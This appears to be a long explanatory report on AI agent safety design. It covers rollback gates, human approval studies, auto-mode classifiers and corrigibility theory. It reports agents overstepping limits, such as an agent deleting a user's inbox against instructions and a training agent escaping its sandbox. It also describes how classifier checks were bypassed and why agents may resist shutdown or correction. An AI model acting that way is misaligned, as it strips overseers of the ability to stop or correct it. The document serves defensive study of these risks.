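No company has an exact simulator of its clerks, customers and suppliers, so a shield like Alshiekh's has to account for everything they might do. If the model includes a clerk who might act on a wrong invoice the moment it appears, hardly any change to the live table counts as recoverable. Leaving people out of the model avoids this problem, but the shield will then allow changes that it shouldn't. The practical solution is to model a small part of the world, such as one database, and to handle separately anything that leaves it.

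Early tests with language models are promising but narrow. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that, when given a planted instruction, a planner reached a prohibited state in 6 of 12 runs without a shield and in none with one. In a larger test with a simple scripted planner, 77% of unshielded runs reached such a state. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. Some of these additional steps occurred in runs that would have been safe without it.

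In both tests, someone had been able to specify the prohibited state. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with changes to cloud infrastructure, where an agent can misunderstand what a change means. A gate can enforce an approval procedure, but the approved change still has some probability of being wrong.

A simple fallback also helps when the model's output is unusable. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes language models that plan how to restore electricity after a failure. If a reply is malformed or includes an action that isn't on the permitted list, ordinary code instead chooses the plan with the highest score, calculated as restored power minus penalties for overloads and unsafe voltages. This check would still accept a poor plan if it was correctly formatted and used only permitted actions.

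### A gate for the billing agent's deletions

For the billing agent, the company could build a gate around the database and its copies. It could define the safe set as every state in which each invoice either is correct in the live table or can be restored within five hours of a mistake. The fallback would be a small program with its own credential that restores a table. The gate would let the agent delete or overwrite rows only while a tested snapshot outside the agent's reach covers them.

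Last night's snapshot doesn't cover this morning's invoices, so the gate first saves the affected rows. The survey *Always-On Agents* points out that a system has to record, as it acts, what it would need for a rollback, because it can't reverse effects it never traced. The gate then loads the copy into a spare database to confirm that it works.

The gate also has to identify every row the deletion would affect, because in many databases deleting a customer automatically deletes the customer's invoices. The gate can run the command inside an open transaction, list every row that changed, and commit only if it has copies of them all. If a clerk has edited one of those rows since the gate copied it, the gate has to copy it again.

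The time limit works like the car's stopping distance. Suppose an hourly check detects missing invoices, restoring a table takes two hours, and the program can restore only one table at a time. If the agent has wrongly emptied n tables, recovery takes up to

1 + 2n hours

Restoring two tables takes five hours and restoring three takes seven, so the gate blocks the agent from emptying a third table until somebody confirms that one of the earlier deletions was intended. Each deletion might be recoverable alone, but together they could take too long to restore from the backup.

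The gate must protect the fallback as well as the invoices. Deleting old snapshots or changing the restore program's password leaves every invoice intact but removes the means of recovery, so the agent should not have permission to do either.

A gate can also track unfinished work. *MENTOR* (2026) compares shields for language-model agents partly by whether they record open duties and stop the agent from ending a task before fulfilling them. For the migration, one such duty would be to convert the remaining invoices or restore the old ones. If the agent's process crashes, the backup program has to take over that duty.

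Restoring the data after a successful attack isn't enough, because the agent may be attacked again. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that restores the files and the agent's memory after a confirmed attack, then withdraws the agent's tools in stages. It removes destructive tools first, then network tools, then the ability to run programs, until the agent can only read. The system moves one stage at a time, so the agent keeps its network access after the first attack. The billing company should remove network tools before destructive ones, because it can restore deleted invoices but not retrieve leaked ones.

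### Messages, secrets and unnoticed errors

The gate can't make a sent email recoverable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that holds outgoing effects in an outbox until they pass its checks and are approved. The delay gives the company time to catch a mistake. Another system, Planarian, records a compensating action for each change it makes to an outside service. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds, so the gate should not rely on an untested refund.

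An agent can leak secrets without changing any data. The deletion gate would let it read the whole customer list, because reading leaves the table intact. If the agent can also send web requests, it can then leak the list. Keeping it within the recoverable set therefore means withholding the ability to send emails or disclose information, or requiring a person's approval.

People can also act on wrong data before anyone restores it. If the agent overwrites some invoices and the billing program runs half an hour later, customers will pay the wrong amounts even if someone restores the table by evening. The company could pause billing until changes are confirmed, but its staff would have to wait for changes that were probably fine.

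The car's backup starts automatically because the switch can measure distance and speed, but the gate has no similar measurement to show that an invoice for €480 should have been for €48. The hourly check would miss the error because no row has disappeared, so the company would start restoring the data only after somebody noticed. If the finance team compares invoices with orders once a month, the company has to keep its copies for longer than a month, or the correct amount may already be gone when the team looks for it.

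## Having people approve or interrupt actions

A clerk who remembers an order can spot that an invoice for €480 should be for €48, an error the deletion gate can't detect. A company can use such knowledge before the agent acts, while it is working, or after it has finished. In each case, someone has to notice the problem, understand it and respond in time.

| | Notice | Understand | Do in time |
|---|---|---|---|
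| Approval before an action | That this prompt differs from the routine ones | What the command will do to the data | Refuse it instead of clicking "allow" |
| Interruption during a run | That the agent has strayed from its task | Whether stopping now would leave work half done | Stop the agent before its next harmful action |
| Review afterwards | An error in work that looks finished | What the right result would have been | Correct it before anyone relies on it |

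*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists another opportunity for human oversight, a preview of the whole plan before the agent starts. Someone who is good at one form of oversight may be bad at another. For example, a developer who reads code carefully may still approve a harmful command. Nobody could have interrupted the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### How often people block a dangerous command

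In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked with a coding agent in a test environment, approving its commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

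Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

In this study, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Keeping the prompts as a second check behind the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

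Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably read more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for her. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, because the stakes didn't change. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and differences between those people could explain part of the fall.

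Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though its earlier articles put the figure at 93%. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, could explain such a high rate, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a developer who checks each one correctly will also approve 97. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

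The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some requests and disagree with them. Many of these rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people catch.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

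Flagged sessions aren't typical, and the model may have graded some wrongly. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The gap is consistent with the paid testers' results, but it isn't enough to conclude that the classifier prevented the harm.

### Studies from outside Anthropic

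People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

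Several differences from Anthropic's test may explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. There were only 18 prompts, so participants had little time to tire. More than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad command among dozens of good ones. The actions in Yan's prompts were also milder, and some participants may have wanted them. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

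In a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve how people judged the rest. This suggests that a sandbox or classifier may not restore people's attention just by reducing the number of prompts, though a session of about 11 minutes is too short to settle the question.

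A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This group blocked the least, about 40%, mainly because people approved the actions when the assistant asked. Yan recruited some of this group's members separately, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Participants in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, so a user's feeling of control is a poor guide to whether approval works.

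Developers report similar habits. In a survey of 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

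In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harm from commands, because a command can expose a password without changing any of the code that the developer later reviews.

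Knowing about the dangers didn't help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, who are unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

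Prompts also fail when they don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so the billing developer would have to open the script to know what she was approving.

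### Interrupting an agent that is already running

A person can interrupt an agent only if she is watching it or something alerts her. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. The experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

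It is less clear how closely people watch. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said they did little monitoring in real time and put effort into planning with the agent beforehand. Watching also gets harder as agents work longer and in larger numbers. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a developer at the robotics company Nuro said he usually runs three or four sessions at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. If it had gone wrong during the night, he probably would not have found out until later that morning.

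Even a person who notices in time may be unable to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. By her account, it had lost her instruction to ask first during context compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number deleted in the hundreds. Her instruction to ask first was only text that the model was supposed to take into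 account, much like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. Software that blocked every deletion until she clicked to approve it would have kept working after the agent lost that text.

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI quickly detected that an agent in a training run had reached the internet from its sandbox, but was slow to stop the run. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful outside query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A company that measured only how fast its staff acknowledge alerts would have rated this response as excellent despite the delay.

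These cases show how interruption fails, but not how often, because people don't report agents that stopped when told to. A company can test its own agent to find out. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a simple procedure in which the tester gives the agent a harmless task with several steps, such as checking a server's health, and after the first or second command tells it to stop. The agent fails if it runs any more commands. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests a gentler kind of interruption, in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws a request during a long task on the web.

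Machinery designers make the emergency stop work independently of the machine's normal controls. ISO 12100 classes it as a complementary measure, so designers may use it in addition to guards, but not in place of them. The equivalent for an agent is a control outside the model that ends the agent's process and revokes its credentials. The developer should be able to reach this control from wherever she is likely to be when an alert arrives, and the company should use it regularly in drills. For the billing agent, the drill should include a stop halfway through a migration.

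### What older industries expect of operators

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need when the automation fails. One AI user interviewed for the 2026 paper described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". A developer who has stopped writing migrations will find it harder to see what is wrong with the agent's.

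Engineers in other industries rely on operators for only a limited share of the protection. When they assess risk in chemical plants, they commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten, even with training, a written procedure and enough time. Designers who need more reliability have to add a protection that works without the operator. Nuclear safety rules in many countries require automatic systems to keep the reactor safe without operator action for an initial period after an accident begins, often 30 minutes.

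A developer who clicks through permission prompts all day probably stops fewer than nine in ten dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers failed far more often than one time in ten. A plant operator's task is also easier in one respect, because an alarm sounds when something is abnormal, while a permission prompt looks the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous.

The company with the billing agent can apply the nuclear rule by assuming that nobody responds for the first half hour after something goes wrong. It can then work out how much damage the agent could do in that time with its current permissions. If the company couldn't repair that damage, it needs a tighter limit or an automatic stop, however good its staff are.

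### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing actions afterward gives people more time, and it suits actions the company can undo. Its weakness is that wrong work often looks finished. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

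The participants did check the code, but they either ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect or found evidence of it and misread it. In the billing example, running the usual tests after the agent's fix might confirm only that the program still starts. To find the overwritten invoices, the developer has to compare a sample of invoices with the original orders.

Reviewers also seem to relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who regularly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth.

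The agents may have improved during those seven months, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. They found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This fits habituation, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments.

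The amount of review a company needs depends partly on the agent it buys, and a company that compares agents only by accuracy would miss this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

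### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode's classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, so it can allow a deletion in one task and block the same deletion in another. A sandbox, by contrast, is a fixed limit that blocks every write outside its folders, whatever the reason. The classifier doesn't tire as a person would, but its judgement may be wrong, as with any model.

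According to Anthropic, the system has two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons through the decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
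| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On its own, the first stage would wrongly block 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, and users would soon turn it off. The second stage cuts that number to four, but it allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The sample has only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, by a standard statistical estimate.

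The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. They removed the results because attackers hide instructions there. But this means the classifier can't always check the agent's facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

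In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the agent took this to cover a force-push, which can erase earlier work from the shared record. The engineers tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed the benefits.

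Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result.

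This evidence doesn't show that the classifier is better than a careful expert. The 52 real actions can't be used to compare the classifier with people, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews and manually approves every action. The paid testers showed how people behave when they click through routine prompts, not when they review each action carefully.

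Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it gives no method for this figure. Teams that adopt auto mode may already have been using agents more heavily, or they may be splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. A pull request can also contain bad code. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, so a real increase in output is plausible, but the 25% doesn't measure how much useful software the teams gained.

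Any real gain also creates more work for reviewers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a pull request review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, perhaps because requests were piling up. A company that replaces approval prompts with a classifier should therefore plan for more review after the agent finishes.

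### Decisions that merit a person's attention

The strongest argument for human review is that people can judge whether an agent is doing what the user wants. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People can supply the knowledge of the user's intent that the classifier lacked when it took "clean up the PR" as permission to erase work.

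Much of this knowledge is most useful before the agent starts. Suppose the billing agent plans to correct every invoice whose amount ends in two zeros. The developer can see immediately that many of the company's ordinary prices end that way. If she sees 40 separate commands instead, each may look reasonable. Reviewing the plan also takes only one decision, made while she is thinking about the task. The agent may still depart from the plan, so its permissions should allow only what the plan needs.

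The other good use of people's time is making rare decisions that have serious consequences. For an article promoting auto mode, Vorwerck interviewed three companies that use it every day, and all three had kept some manual checks. An engineer at Gusto approves each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. The Nuro developer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let Claude send messages to other people without asking. These are mostly actions that nobody could fully undo.

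*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly for supervision during a run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, and people who look only at finished work miss many errors. These are good reasons to want supervision, but they don't show that people can supply it for hours at a time. Having people approve a few chosen actions is more realistic than having them watch constantly.

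### Designs that keep human review useful

An agent has to request approval before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control. The software around the agent should hold the action until somebody decides, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to ask.

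The request should also show the action's effects. "Delete 3,212 invoices, of which 2,950 are paid" is easier to judge than a database command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Careful developers may both inspect changes and review risky requests closely, so the survey can't show that displaying changes causes better decisions, but trying it takes little effort.

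Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, if the developer rejects a command to delete old invoices, the agent may look for another way to delete them. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, as a system does when it offers an "always allow" button after the tenth identical prompt, because the user may only be tired.

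For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too many of the agent's pull requests, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. They haven't tested either measure. Rotation also brings in reviewers who know less about the project and may miss errors that a regular reviewer would catch.

A company can test its approval process by planting wrong proposals, as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with software that blocks each test action before it can do harm. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals, how often they refuse or edit them, and how long they need to take competent control after an alert. Late on a busy afternoon, the billing company could plant a migration that would double some customers' bills and see whether the second developer stops it. If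 she usually doesn't, the agent is in practice running without approval, and the company should set the agent's permissions accordingly.

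## Agents that might work against correction

When the developer notices that the billing agent is ruining invoices and tells it to stop, she relies on the agent, or the software around it, to obey. So far the main obstacle to override has been limited human attention, but an agent that can run commands might also interfere with the override. Long before language models could use tools, theorists asked whether an agent would have a reason to interfere. Researchers now measure how models respond when told to stop.

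### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose an agent earns one point for each invoice it corrects, and for nothing else. If somebody stops it halfway through 1,000 invoices, it earns 500 points, and if it prevents the stop, it earns 1,000. It doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer the second outcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

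The same reasoning applies to changing the agent's goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goal. If the developer wants to reward accuracy instead of the number of corrections, the change will lower the agent's expected number of corrections, so the agent has an incentive to prevent it. This holds even if the agent understands that the developer never meant to reward the count.

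Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may serve one goal and harm another, so the argument needs further assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. A request to stop is also evidence that somebody has seen a problem. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the thing it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. He disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, but he accepts that some current systems resist in some situations, which is enough to matter to a company with a database to protect.

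Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent at least tolerates being altered or turned off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or reports them. It also keeps itself correctable as it changes, and any helper program it creates must obey stop commands too.

A stop button becomes harder to rely on when an agent, unlike a simple program, can foresee the button and influence whether anyone presses it. Suppose the invoice agent expects to earn 1,000 points if nobody interferes, and the company adds a reward for shutting down on command. If the reward is 100 points, the agent gains by preventing the command, while at 5,000 it gains by provoking the command, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect removes both incentives,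 and that amount changes as the work goes well or badly.

A method called utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward for shutdown to match what the agent expects to earn when nobody shuts it down. Soares and colleagues show that the agent can still have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a device that presses its shutdown button on tails. It would then stay on only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, so the method would set the reward for shutdown at 10 as well. The agent would value the device at 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

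The rule also gives the agent no reason to keep its helper programs under control. If one that obeys stop commands takes slightly more effort to write than one that ignores them, the agent will write the one that ignores them.

Later designs try to remove the incentive in other ways. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escaped human control would turn itself off. But an agent that can't shut itself down might do harm to make people do it. Thorstad describes another design, by Cullen and colleagues, that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In small simulated mazes, their agents learned to choose at random between run lengths, even when they could have collected more coins in a longer run. Thorstad calls this lost performance a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown how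 common resistance is.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model an agent that is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence of it. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the billing agent is considering a mass correction. It estimates that the correction is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0.

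| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to an overseer with error rate e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e |

A perfect overseer allows the correction when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring gains 4 points over acting at once. This gives the agent a reason to defer even if nobody has programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

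Real overseers make mistakes. If the developer wrongly refuses good corrections and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate e, the agent does better by deferring only if 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so e must be below 0.4. The threshold falls as the agent grows more confident. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring beats acting at once by

10 × (1 − p − e)

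The agent therefore defers only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself. An agent that is 95% sure it is right will defer only to an overseer who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also have different effects. An overseer who approves everything makes deferring worth 2, the same as acting at once, so she provides no protection but gives the agent no reason to avoid her. Wrong refusals make deferring unattractive. Anthropic's paid testers allowed about 86% of dangerous commands. If the overseer in this example approved bad actions at that rate, the agent would still defer as long as she refused fewer than about 9% of good ones.

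Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. An agent with no idea what people want would defer readily but would rarely have anything useful to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible.

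### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The calculation uses the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the correction is good with probability 0.6, but the agent believes the figure is 0.99. With an overseer who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and acting at once is worth 2, so the company needs her to review the correction. The agent would still act at once, because it expects to be wrong only 1% of the time.

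*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want from their orders can do better than one that follows every order literally. But this result assumes that the robot has a sound model of people's preferences. A robot obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras, and less than it should if the model leaves out something people care about. For example, if the billing agent's model covers speed and accuracy but not audit rules, the agent will see an order to leave last year's invoices alone as a mistake. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

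*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how much harm a faulty model can do. A correct system can earn at most 2, but one system in ten has a sign error that makes a harmful action look excellent. In half of those cases the action loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the correct systems could earn. Adding a stop command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore the command.

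If the designers instead force the system to obey, the person can order a safe action worth 1 and stop any system that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty system can find a way around the point where someone could stop it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. For a company installing a stop control, Carey's argument is better, because the control exists for cases in which the agent's judgement has failed, and the agent would use that same judgement to decide whether to obey. He recommends a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. A control that ends the agent's process from outside the model is a practical version of this, provided the agent can't change it.

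### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns from rewards may come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, somebody shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the outside boxes.

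Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour instead of as part of its task. The robot is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that this holds for Q-learning, a standard learning method, which values each action by assuming that the robot will make the best available choice next, even if somebody then forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, includes the forced action when it values the action before it, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions, but a simple change to the method fixes this.

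The proof requires that early in training, interruptions sometimes fail, so that the agent can still explore every option. Their success rate can then rise towards 100%. Such failures are acceptable for a robot practising in a test warehouse, but not for an agent connected to a live database.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, known as policy search, can be made safe in this way. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover today's agents. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem, because the agent should prepare for them. If the billing agent knows maintenance starts at 2 a.m., it should finish its current batch of invoices without trying to postpone the maintenance.

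### Systems designed to do less

Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will accept correction, so some researchers would restrict what agents can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Capability control includes confining the system, limiting its abilities or information, and installing tripwires that shut it down when they detect a warning sign. Bostrom thought these measures were useful during development but would help at most temporarily with a system far more intelligent than people.

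One such design is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, judged oracles safer than systems that act freely, but warned that an oracle could still influence the world through the people who read its answers. An oracle version of the billing agent would list invoices that might be wrong, and the developer would correct them. It could not overwrite anything itself, but a persuasive wrong answer could lead her to overwrite a correct invoice.

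*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. It could help researchers or serve as a guardrail, estimating how likely another agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking actions above a chosen level of risk. For the billing company, the guardrail would resemble auto mode's classifier, except that its designers would aim for honest probabilities. It would still need accurate information about what each action does.

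In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control users give up, and argue that the risk to people grows at each level. They oppose developing systems at the highest level, which can write and run their own code beyond any limits set in advance. A coding agent in a well-configured sandbox is below that level, so their position allows many present uses of agents, but it would rule out letting the agent rewrite the sandbox.

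*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege inside the model. The method splits the model's large tables of numbers into ordered parts and lets the operator choose how many parts each request may use. Using fewer parts limits the computations the model can perform, which lowers its ability instead of teaching it to refuse. The researchers report suppressing chosen abilities with limited damage to others. The method might one day let a company run an invoice agent without the model's hacking skills, though the company would have to check that related coding skills survived.

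### Whether restriction can last

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies using AI systems that only advise people will fall behind competitors using agents, which can act on their own. A person has to carry out each suggestion from an advisory system, which is slow and expensive. An agent can also become more capable by choosing for itself what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

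The spread of coding agents fits this prediction, as does the habit among Claude Code users of removing their own permission prompts. But the argument depends on competitive pressure, which varies by task. A company gains little from letting an agent email invoices unsupervised if a clerk can approve the whole batch in a minute. The argument is also weaker against a guardrail, which doesn't have to compete with the agent it checks.

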